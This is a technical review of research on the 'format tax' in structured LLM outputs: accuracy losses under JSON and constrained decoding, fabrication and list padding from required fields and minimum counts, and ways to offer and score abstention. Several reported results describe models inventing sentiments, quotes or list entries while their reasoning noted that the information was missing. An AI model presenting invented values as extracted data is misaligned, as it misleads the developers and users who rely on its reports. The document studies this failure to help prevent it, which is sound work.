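Models often get fewer questions right when they have to use a format such as JSON with a free-text answer field, even though the format, unlike a closed list, can't leave out the right answer. This loss, called the format tax, is a model's accuracy when it answers freely minus its accuracy when it must answer in a set format.

A fixed format can weaken the model's reasoning in two ways. A prompt that asks for JSON may change what the model writes, and constrained decoding may block tokens that the model would have used. Early comparisons changed both at once, which made it hard to tell which one a developer should fix.

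### An early finding and an objection to it

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models reasoning and classification tasks in free text and in several formats. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76.0% right in free text and 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Nearly all of its JSON was readable, so syntax errors don't explain the drop. They probably explain much more of Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 86.5% to 23.4%, since about 60% of its JSON outputs contained errors. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell by almost nothing. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, models often did at least as well with a setting that guarantees valid JSON as they did in free text.

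Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were unequal. Kurt works for .txt, which makes the constrained decoding software Outlines, and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is easy to check. In one of the worst-scoring conditions, the model had to join the last letters of four names. The prompt told it to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or describe the fields.

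Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the required JSON with a worked example, and ran the same model, Llama 3 8B, with and without enforcement. Accuracy was 77% with enforcement and 73% without, whereas the original chart showed less than 10% for JSON. The four-point difference is about six of the 150 questions, so it is weak evidence that enforcement helps. The rerun is much stronger evidence that the original prompt caused most of the original drop in accuracy.

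Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found the same weakness when they enforced JSON under prompts written for free text. One version of Mistral 7B scored 71.5% accuracy on a reading test when the prompt described the JSON and 4.6% when it did not. Developers who enforce a format therefore also need to describe it in the prompt.

### Separating the request from the enforcement

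*The Format Tax* tested ten models on competition maths, graduate science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each model answered freely, then with a prompt that asked for the format, and then with the same prompt under constrained decoding. In the six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by a further 1.6. Of 144 comparisons on the maths, science and logic questions, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and four showed a significant gain. Adding examples or a fuller description of the format did not eliminate the loss.

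A correct answer counted even if the JSON around it was broken, so the drop in accuracy reflects worse answers. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy did not recover.

A likely reason is that the request for a format changes how much reasoning the model writes down. Formatted outputs were shorter than free ones in 71% of cases, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens. Where the length changed most, in either direction, more than 40% of the answers that had been right in free text became wrong.

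The results were different for the four closed models, which only their developers can run. The table shows the average change from free answers, in percentage points, on the maths, science and logic questions.

| Model | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

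The three newer models did no worse on average when the prompt only asked for a format. Much of the gain for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok came from the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have helped them work through the clues more reliably.

The drop in GPT-5.4 nano's score under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. On competition maths, the model scored 88.9% in free text and slightly more in enforced JSON, but only 29.5% in enforced XML, where it skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and constraint. The likely explanation is that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and the skill did not carry over to other formats.

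### Where two careful studies agree and differ

Nguyen and colleagues, who proved that under certain conditions masking cannot lower accuracy, also tested enforcement on eleven open-weight models. They kept the prompt and the expected format the same and changed only whether the program enforced the format. On school maths problems and the last-letter task, accuracy was always at least as high with enforcement as without it.

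On the last-letter task, the largest gain from ruling out invalid answers was for Llama 3 8B, which rose from 53.6% to 71.0% when the schema accepted only answers of exactly four letters. Enforcing valid JSON without this rule left it at 53.6%. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the rule, the answer became "oyaa". Such a rule helps because it adds information about the correct answer, in this case that four names give four letters. Developers often have no comparable rule for open questions.

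Both studies attribute most of the format tax to the prompt. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on the last-letter task when it reasoned in plain text and then gave a short JSON answer, but 2.0% when it had to put the reasoning inside the JSON as well. The program enforced the format in both cases, so the difference came from where the prompt told the model to reason. Qwen3.5-9B, a stronger model, dropped only from 92.8% to 88.9%, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better with everything inside the JSON.

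The studies disagree on whether enforcement itself helps or hurts, partly because they score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software cannot read it in the required format. On the maths problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 86.7% when JSON was enforced, largely because almost none of its unenforced outputs were readable. Many of those answers might have counted even without enforcement under the lenient scoring of *The Format Tax*. Where a model already wrote readable JSON, enforcing the format alone made little or no difference. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% on the last-letter task with or without enforcement.

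That leaves the average loss of 1.6 points unexplained. The mask may have altered the reasoning inside the constrained output. *The Format Tax* also used random sampling, while Nguyen and colleagues always took the most probable token in their standard tests. Always taking the most probable token gives a mask fewer chances to lead to unusual text.

An average can also hide large differences between models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. An early run had put Qwen's accuracy at just 27.2% because the test mistakenly cut off the model's thinking. It makes sense to run the same questions with and without enforcement on the model that will be deployed, and to check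 that neither run hits a length limit.

### Which models lose most

Training a model to follow instructions may make it more sensitive to enforced formats. Schall and de Melo compared instruction-tuned models with base models, which have learned only to continue text, on a reading test where the answer is a phrase from a passage. All six instruction-tuned models did worse when forced to answer in JSON, by 2.4 to 11.3 points. Only two of the five base models improved on this test, although the researchers conclude that base models often benefit. Llama 3 8B rose from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral 7B from 64.7% to 71.5%, while the other three fell by 17 to 34 points.

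The researchers suggest that instruction-tuned models tend to start with ordinary phrases, which the JSON format rules out. However, the test marked any output containing the correct phrase as correct, which favours long free-text answers. Some of the measured loss may therefore be only because the JSON answers were shorter.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so a fixed format lowers accuracy when a question is already near the limit of what the model can do. On school maths problems, JSON changed the accuracy of four models by at most four points. On the hardest level of a competition maths set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON. Even Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on another competition, a difference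 of seven answers out of 133.

Haiku lost nothing in the table above, but the schemas were very different. *The Format Tax* had the model fill in its reasoning and its answer. Fan also asked for a statement of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of every step. When Haiku received the same requests but could answer in prose, it scored 80.7%, so the extra instructions account for only part of the loss. Much of the rest came from the long JSON hitting the token limit. But GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled the limit and no output was cut short.

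Enforcing a format on very small models can hide their errors from the software that receives the answers. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on short tasks such as arithmetic and logic problems. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. One model, SmolLM2, became more accurate because it had followed the format badly when the prompt only asked for it.

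A second test involved 200 calendar requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B got every detail right in 91.5% of cases when JSON was requested but not enforced, and in 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations. In one, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would accept.

This result is puzzling because all the calendar outputs were valid in both conditions, and a mask that blocks only invalid tokens should barely affect outputs that are valid anyway. Something else probably differed, such as a field order or spacing that the decoder imposed but the validity check did not require. Ray treats the loss as a property of the whole system, including the serving software, and found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different program enforced the same schema. Counting valid outputs would not have revealed these changes in accuracy,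 so a developer also has to check the values.

### Why an answer-only format limits what a model can work out

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of computation steps in sequence before it produces a token. To do more, it has to write intermediate results and read them back. A format that allows only "yes" or "no" prevents this.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved this in *CRANE*. Suppose a model must say whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one point to another. Finding a route may take more steps as the map grows. If the format permits only a one-token answer, the model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however large the input. The route problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, which contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as most specialists believe, no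 model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every map in a single token. The same limit applies to any finite list of permitted answers.

Reasoning removes the limit because the model can write more text for larger problems. The researchers use an earlier result that a suitable model with a fixed number of layers can imitate any computer program by writing one token for each step. They show that a grammar can preserve this ability if it allows reasoning before the restricted answer. Their proof concerns what is possible as problems grow, so it does not predict that a particular model will fail a particular short question. It also does not apply when a model reasons freely before the constraint begins.

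Leaving out the reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy. In an example from Fan, GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard maths problems when it answered in free text. It solved 10% when the service forced it to submit its answer directly as input to another program, which it did without writing any reasoning first.

### Why field order matters

A schema with a reasoning field can still cause this problem if the answer field comes first. The model writes from left to right, so it must choose the answer before writing any reasoning. The reasoning can then explain or defend the answer but cannot change it.

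In the study by Tam and colleagues, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo on the last-letter task put "answer" before "reason". Only the free-text replies had the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison measured the effect of field order along with that of JSON. The mistake is easy to miss because programs that read JSON normally look up fields by name and ignore their order. A developer should put the reasoning field first in both the schema and the prompt's example, then check that the raw outputs keep that order.

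A reasoning field does not always help, even when it comes before the answer. In a small test by Ray, adding one to the schema raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%. But when Schall and de Melo added a "thinking" field to their reading test, all eleven models got worse, and Phi-3 fell from 63.2% to 36.8%. Their task mostly required copying a phrase, so there was little to gain from reasoning. They had also limited answers on this test to 64 tokens, and if that limit still applied, the reasoning could have used up the tokens before the answer began.

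### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning in ordinary text before the format applies. The model can reason in a separate first pass, in a thinking phase hidden from the user, or at the start of the same reply.

In a two-pass approach, the model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention a format, then converts its answer to the required format. Tam and colleagues found that this nearly matched free text for most models, although Llama 3 8B made some errors in the conversion. In *The Format Tax*, two passes did significantly better than a single formatted pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in two. They were sometimes more accurate than the original free-text answers. The second prompt repeated the question, so the model could revise its answer as well as reformat it. That helped here, but a formatting pass may also change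 a correct answer.

A thinking phase gave larger gains but was less dependable. It significantly improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. Most of the reasoning was finished before the format constraint took effect. Although the prompt still asked for the format, the model rarely mentioned it while thinking, and the amount of thinking depended on the difficulty of the question.

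Fan tested a version in which the model reasoned in prose and then restated its solution in JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free text, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. In Ray's small test, converting the answer to JSON after the reasoning scored 40.7%, the best of the four JSON methods compared. These gains suggest that the models could still solve the problems, but the format had interfered.

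Two passes roughly double the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues avoid most of that increase by letting the model reason freely first, then switching on constrained decoding in the same reply, which added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments. When the program also enforced what counts as a valid number, this method was more accurate than two passes on the maths problems for all nine models they compared. Banerjee and colleagues similarly switch between free and constrained text, and report gains of up to 10 percentage points over both ordinary constrained decoding and free generation on symbolic reasoning tasks.

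Reasoning first works less well for writing, where the formatted text is itself the answer. In *The Format Tax*, asking Qwen3-8B to write directly in LaTeX lowered its quality score by 13.7 points, and a second pass reduced the loss to 6.1. Even with the LaTeX markup removed before grading, the loss was 10.1 points for direct writing and 2.5 for two passes, so the prose itself was worse. Thinking beforehand did not reliably help. For a long document, it is safer to have the model write plain prose and let ordinary software add the markup.

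## Required fields and minimum counts when the information is missing

A required field is one that every valid output must contain. If its permitted values include null, the model can leave it empty. Otherwise the model has to enter something, whether or not the input supports it. A minimum count has a similar effect on a list. If the schema requires at least three complaints and the customer made only one, an accurate list can't meet the minimum. Under constrained decoding, the mask prevents the model from breaking these rules, but many models also follow them when the schema appears only in the prompt.

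### One question in three formats

Usman built *PhantomFill* to measure the effect of the format alone. The model gets the same input and question each time and answers in one of three formats: a few sentences of prose, JSON in which every field accepts an escape value, or JSON with required fields and no escape value.

Besides the support tickets, the benchmark has forty social media posts on subjects such as health claims and urban policy. Each shows engagement counts (for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but no reply text. The model has to report how people reacted. The strictest schema requires a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

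The replies are missing by design, so any definite value in these fields is a fabrication, and a short program can score the JSON. A language model judged the prose answers, and a second judge from a different model family gave the same verdict 93% of the time. The table shows how often each model made up a reaction, usually over 40 trials per format.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
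|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Six other open-weight models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The result is clearest for GPT-5.5, which made up a reaction in 1 of 40 trials in prose and in all 40 with required fields. For instance, it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never been shown. It could evidently detect that the replies were missing, since its answers in the other two formats noted this. The 95% intervals are 0 to 13% for prose and 91 to 100% for required fields, so chance can't explain the difference.

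### How far the result extends to other models

The evidence that the form itself causes fabrication, as Usman concludes, is much weaker for most of the other models. All nine open-weight models made up reactions in 100% of their answers with required fields, but they also did so in 65% to 100% of their prose answers. For six of them, the prose rate was at least 92%, which left little room for an increase. Gemma 4 e4B had the largest increase, from 65% to 100%. Claude Sonnet fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in prose.

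The other two Claude models had low rates mostly because they refused the format. Haiku scored 0% because it replied in prose all 40 times, explaining why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and made something up in about half of the remaining 14. Software that expects JSON would treat these refusals as failures.

Such a failure may still be preferable to a made-up value, because someone will notice it. *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence*, by Lijin, gives the example of a user who sends a photo of an elephant to a program that reads receipts. A model answering in free text can point out the mistake. If the schema accepts only receipts, the model has to return a meaningless receipt, which turns an obvious software error into a subtle error in the data. Lijin works for Boundary, which makes a competing tool for extracting data from free text, but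 the argument doesn't depend on which tool a developer uses.

Refusals also depend on the subject. On the tickets, GPT-5.5 again fabricated answers in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials across the three formats, with 20 trials per format, while none of the three Claude models made anything up. Sonnet had invented a crowd's opinions in 90% of trials, but it refused all 20 times to invent a customer's. Opus returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which software could at least read. Usman suggests that safety training may make models more reluctant to invent one person's words than to summarise a crowd's opinions. The ticket schema also required a verbatim quote, which may have made it more obvious that the information was missing. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were not due to general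 caution.

All the inputs are synthetic, and each one either plainly contains the evidence or lacks it entirely. Real documents often contain part of the answer, so these percentages don't predict how often a deployed system will fabricate.

### Enforcing the schema and forbidding guesses

In the main test, the schema was only in the prompt, so a model could ignore it. Usman repeated the test on the posts using constrained decoding with five open-weight models. The models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in every trial with one.

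Across about 200 of these outputs, no model used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. In twelve outputs, models used it for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical one of these, the model gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody wrote and then reported insufficient evidence about the controversy.

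Usman infers that the models avoid the escape value when using it would mean giving no answer. But all five models had made up reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so they may have taken the likes as sufficient evidence of how people felt and not recognised that information was missing. This explanation is simpler and fits equally well. Whichever is right, adding an escape value to the schema did not help these models.

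Another test added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. This instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose on an earlier version of the task. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, whose fabrication rate stayed at 100%. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null in every field, and Opus did well with or without the instruction. Usman ran only ten trials per model, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

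No value that the schema allowed here would have satisfied the instruction. A developer who has reduced fabrication with a sentence in the prompt could therefore bring the fabrication back by switching to a strict schema, and would see no error.

### Which fields contain the invented values

On the tickets, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, complaints in three and a quote in none. In the quote field, which accepted free text, it wrote "no quote available". It could not give a similar answer in the sentiment field, which allowed only a choice of three moods.

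The model made up complaints in only 15% of trials, even though the complaints list had a minimum count. The entries in that list are text, so they can hold a disclaimer. This doesn't support Usman's grouping of lists with a minimum count with closed lists, as places where a disclaimer does not fit. The closed-list field without an escape value was by far the most dangerous part of the schema. Such fields are easy to find, and Usman suggests a program that flags all of them before anyone uses the schema.

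A disclaimer in a text field helps a person reading the record, but software may miss it. A program that counts tickets with a customer quote would include a ticket with "no quote available" in that field unless someone had programmed it to exclude that phrase. Null avoids this problem because it has the same meaning in every record.

### Minimum counts and padded lists

Usman's inputs contained nothing to extract. More often, a document contains something, but less than the schema requires. In an example from *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026), an email contained one request, about how a colleague divides working time, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence of explanation from the email, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

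The researchers tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. Both researchers checked how many true items each document held, and they registered their main analyses in advance. The table covers documents with fewer true items than the three or five requested. A list counts as padded if it has more entries than the document has true items.

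| What the prompt or schema specified | Padded lists |
|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% |
| A maximum in the schema | 35.7% |
| "Up to" the number, in the prompt | 42.7% |
| "Exactly" the number, in the prompt | 50.9% |
| A minimum in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% |
| The same minimum, with a line saying that fewer is fine | about 31% |
| An enforced minimum | 90.1% |
| An enforced minimum, with "N/A" as an option | 51.0% |

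Models listed too many items 34.5% of the time even without a requested count, and 55.4% of the time with a minimum, so only the difference is due to the minimum. When a model's list had been exactly right without a count, adding a minimum led it to pad the list 35.2% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a maximum. A minimum did not make lists longer when the document already contained enough items.

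The prompt asked for all the requests, but the schema required at least three, and the models followed the schema. Barali and Paudel grant that the models were partly just following instructions. They still count padding, rather than a short list, as the error because a developer writes a schema once, before seeing the documents, and because a short list is still correct data while a padded one is wrong and passes every format check. Their measure of how much the lists grew does not depend on that choice.

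The 90.1% rate with an enforced minimum is expected, since the decoder rules out almost every shorter list. About 80% of the extra entries were real text from the document but not the kind of item requested, like Alan's sign-off. With an unenforced minimum, the figure was 63%. A program that checks whether each entry occurs in the document would remove nearly all the invented ones, but 46.6% of all extra entries in the unenforced case passed this check. Finding these mistakes takes someone who knows the right answer, as it does when real citations are attached to the wrong claim.

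### Why the usual remedies only partly work

Under an enforced minimum count, offering models "N/A" and telling them when to use it reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models barely used "N/A" and still padded 83% and 90% of their lists.

Telling the models that fewer items were fine worked better, but they then left out 24.3% of the true items, up from 17.0% when the prompt gave no count. Lijin warns of a similar trade-off, arguing that the more a prompt discusses errors, the more often the model will report one. Lijin offers no measurements, but this result is consistent with that warning.

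Automatic retries made padding much more common. Many programs that check an output against a schema send a failed reply back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this with lists that fell short of the minimum, including accurate ones. Qwen3.5-9B padded 10.0% of its lists before the retry and 69.0% after it, while Kimi K3's share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. The error message repeats the minimum, which probably prompts the model to add entries.

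Reasoning before the answer didn't help either. Under an unenforced minimum, Qwen3.5-9B padded 81% to 83% of its lists with thinking on, compared with 43% to 47% with thinking off. In nearly 90% of the padded cases, its reasoning mentioned that the document had too few items. Like GPT-5.5 on the posts without replies, the model could apparently detect that information was missing and still produce an answer.

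Minimums of three or five are rare in practice. Of 9,542 real schemas, 7.7% set a minimum of at least one on a list of text entries or objects, and 0.3% set a minimum of two or more. But even a minimum of one causes errors when the document has no items. On 105 such documents, models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time with no minimum, 42.3% with an unenforced minimum of one, and 82.4% when the decoder enforced that minimum.

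The study tested no closed models, which may pad their lists less. GPT-5.5 failed 3 times out of 20 on the list of complaints, which suggests that they do, though the sample is small. The effect is not limited to small models, since six larger open-weight models on commercial services all lengthened their lists when given a minimum count.

### How benchmarks score a missing value

Benchmarks can penalise, ignore or even reward invented values. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction from 35 PDF documents and distinguishes three states for each field: it holds a value, is explicitly null, or is absent from the output. A model makes an omission error when it leaves out a field whose value is in the document, and a fabrication error when it enters a value where the correct answer is null. A developer may want to treat these errors very differently, because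 only fabrication adds false information. However, the benchmark's main pass rate counts both as failures, so it does not show which one a model is prone to.

When the researchers repeated their test with the vendors' enforced formats, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. They suggest that a model writing JSON freely can skip a difficult field or enter null, while an enforced schema makes it include every mandatory field. This may explain some of the drop, but the vendors' systems also rejected some schemas as too complex. All of them rejected the CV schema, which had produced valid output 62% of the time when it was only in the prompt.

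Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, take the opposite approach to missing values. Their benchmark, developed at Apple, tests how well models extract data from images. Its standard prompt tells the model what to enter when it cannot find a required value and the schema has no default:

| Type of field | Value to enter |
|---|---|
| Closed list | The first value on the list |
| Text | "#" |
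| Number | 0, or the nearest permitted value |
| Yes or no | No |
| Date | 1 January 1970 |
| List with a minimum count | Exactly the minimum number of placeholders |

The same prompt includes an instruction never to hallucinate values. A "#" is plainly a placeholder, and a date in 1970 often looks suspicious, but the first value on a closed list looks like any other answer. Under the first-value rule, the support ticket would list the customer as "satisfied".

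Feng and colleagues used the same rules to generate the reference answers, so a model earns credit for entering the first value. This makes scoring consistent when a schema does not allow null, but a good score does not show whether a model can report missing information. A developer who copies the prompt into a working system will also fill the database with these first values.

Defaults in a schema can hide errors in the same way. In one of Lijin's examples, the schema included an instruction for GPT-5.2 to assume a quantity of 1 if the receipt did not specify one. The receipt showed a quantity of 0.46 for bananas, but the model returned 1. A reader can't tell from that output whether the model misread the number or used the default.

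### What the vendors advise

OpenAI recommends telling the model in the prompt what to do when the input does not suit the task, such as returning empty values or a fixed sentence. This works only if the schema has a text field for the sentence, or fields that accept null or an empty entry for the empty values. OpenAI also lets developers enforce minimum counts, but does not warn that a document may contain too few items.

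According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, a model that must fill a required field answers mainly from its training data if the prompt lacks the necessary context. Fields are optional by default, but a developer can make them required. The guide recommends allowing null values to reduce hallucinations. In its example, a weather forecast mentions no wind speed for Tuesday. Wind speed is a required field that accepts null, so the output contains null for that day. Humidity is optional, and the output leaves it out on days when the forecast doesn't mention it.

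Anthropic's advice mostly concerns tool calls, in which a model fills in the values another program needs to run. If the user hasn't supplied a required value, Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says Opus models are much more likely to notice and ask for it, while Sonnet models may ask or infer a reasonable value. Anthropic's *Define tools* adds that Haiku models may infer missing values. Usman's results on the posts match this description for Opus and Sonnet but not for Haiku, which refused every time.

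When a model returns values outside a closed list, Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* suggests enforcing the schema, shortening the list or adding examples. These steps keep the model to the list but don't stop it from choosing a value that the input doesn't support. Developers can also create required fields by accident. According to Anthropic's guide to structured outputs, the company's Java library marks every field as required when it generates a schema from a program's data types, even fields the developer marked as optional.

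### A test of newer models

The more recent *Calling the AI bluff* tested 16 models on 27 September 2026, using pairs of synthetic web pages that differed by one row. Only one page in each pair gave the requested fact, but both contained a similar-looking decoy. For example, a page without the current price might still say "Was $493.00". The publisher, Earn Honest Dollar, is a marketplace where AI agents buy and sell services, and it has an interest in showing that buyers need to test what they buy.

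When told to use null for any value not on the page and not to guess, the models made up 116 of 574 missing values (20.2%). Without that instruction, they made up 405 of 573 (70.7%). Every model improved with the instruction. On the page with the old price, all 16 gave $493 as the current price without the instruction, and only one did with it.

| Model | Made-up values without the instruction | With the instruction |
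|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26 of 36 | 13 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 35 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

This looks like the opposite of Usman's finding that an instruction made no difference for most models. The results most likely differ because null was available here, so a model could follow the instruction and still return the requested JSON. The marketplace seems to have removed the whole instruction for the comparison, so part of the improvement may come from mentioning null rather than from forbidding guesses.

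The published scores cover only the pages where the value was missing. A model that returned null every time would have had a perfect score, so the test doesn't show how many correct values the models left out because of the instruction. The marketplace also ran each model only once, which makes the ranking of similar models unreliable.

Using a specialised service did not guarantee better results. Firecrawl, a commercial extraction service tested on its free plan, made up 24 of 36 missing values despite the instruction, each time by copying the decoy. When GPT-6 Luna checked the returned values against the page, it caught 38 of 49 made-up values and rejected none of 47 correct ones.

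### Repairing the ticket schema

Suppose a developer's schema for the support ticket requires one of three moods, at least three complaints and a quote. The repaired version keeps all three fields and adds a fourth that ordinary software fills in.

| Field | Faulty schema | Repaired schema | Value when there is no transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript available | Not included | Yes or no, set by software | No |
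| Customer sentiment | "satisfied", "neutral" or "frustrated" | The same three, or "insufficient evidence" | "insufficient evidence" |
| Main complaints | At least three entries | Any number of entries, or null | null |
| Representative quote | Text | Text or null | null |

**Transcript available.** The ticket already records that nobody transcribed the call, so a program can detect this and fill in the other fields without using a language model. This is the safest repair, but it works only when the whole source is missing. A transcript may exist and still not show how the customer felt, so the other fields need escape values as well.

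The **customer sentiment** field needs an escape value other than "neutral", which describes a customer who was neither pleased nor annoyed. The field's description should include an instruction to judge the mood from the transcript alone. Otherwise the model may again infer "frustrated" from the priority and the number of earlier calls. If the company finds such guesses useful, they belong in a separate field whose name identifies them as predictions.

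Without the minimum, the **main complaints** field has one entry when the customer made one complaint. An empty list now means the customer had no complaints, and null means it is unknown whether there were any. If both cases appeared as an empty list, a monthly report would count every untranscribed call as a call without complaints.

If the transcript has no representative quote, the model returns null instead of one of the various disclaimers it might otherwise write. When it does return a quote, software can check that the quote appears in the transcript. This check catches invented quotes but not real ones that misrepresent the call.

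The schema still marks every field as required, as OpenAI's system requires, but each field the model fills in now allows a value that means the information is missing. The developer should explain in the prompt when to use these values, since the paired-page test suggests that this makes a large difference. The developer should also make sure that the software accepts these values as valid and doesn't make the model try again.

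Nobody has tested this exact schema, and the results will depend on the model. GPT-5.5 used the escape values on all 20 of Usman's untranscribed tickets. The five open-weight models Usman tested under enforcement never used them when they were needed, so with models like these the developer would have to rely mainly on the software check for a transcript.

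## Giving the model a way to decline

A program can check a support ticket for a missing transcript before the model sees it, but it cannot check in advance whether the model can answer a question correctly. In question answering, the model itself therefore has to decide when to decline. Developers and testers can give it that option in several ways, which require it to judge different things.

### Ways to offer abstention

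The simplest way to let a model decline is to add "I don't know" or "Unknown" to the answer options. This choice means that the model can't pick an answer, and software can count it as easily as an escape value in a schema.

Choosing "none of the above" instead means that the right answer isn't listed. If the question is the capital of Australia and the options are Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, "none of the above" is correct, and a model can choose it without being uncertain. When the right answer is listed, offering "none of the above" can lead models to choose it wrongly. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), adding it as a fifth option lowered one vision model's accuracy on a bird-recognition test from 61.4% to 55.7%.

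A developer can also give permission in the instructions, for example with "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN". This works for free text too, which has no list of options, but models often ignore it. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gave eleven models permission to answer "none" and removed the right answer from each question. The models still picked an answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time.

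Even before anyone writes a prompt, training has changed how readily a model declines to answer. In one common method, the model attempts each question several times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above the group's average. If only right answers earn a point, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than declining. In *TruthRL* (2025), this reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes an alternative that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, the models trained with a three-level reward like this continued to abstain.

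Three reward levels can also teach a model to decline too often. When every attempt at a question is either wrong or an abstention, abstaining scores best. *KARL* (2026) describes how such questions can come to dominate what the model learns about abstaining, a problem it calls abstention collapse. The size of the reward also matters. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

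### Two errors to report together

A model gives a false answer when it answers an unanswerable question, and makes a false abstention when it declines an answerable one. The invented counts below show why a tester needs to count both errors. Each model gets 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions.

| Question and response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 70 | 47 |
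| Answerable, wrong answer | 10 | 8 |
| Answerable, declined | 20 | 45 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 30 | 55 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 70 | 45 |

Both models decline 90 of the 200 questions, so they have the same abstention rate (45%) and the same coverage (55%). But Model A has a false-answer rate of 30% and a false-abstention rate of 20%, while Model B's rates are 55% and 45%. Model B declines equally often whether or not an answer exists, so its abstentions don't indicate which questions are answerable. It is easy to bring either rate to zero by letting the other rise. For example, a model that declines every question never gives a false answer, but its false-abstention rate is 100%.

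A question is "answerable" if a right answer exists, even if the model doesn't know it. If Model A would have got half of its 20 declined questions wrong, declining spared the user ten wrong answers. The false-abstention rate alone therefore overstates the harm. To correct for this, the tester has to measure how the model does on those questions when it must answer.

### An "Unknown" option on true/false questions

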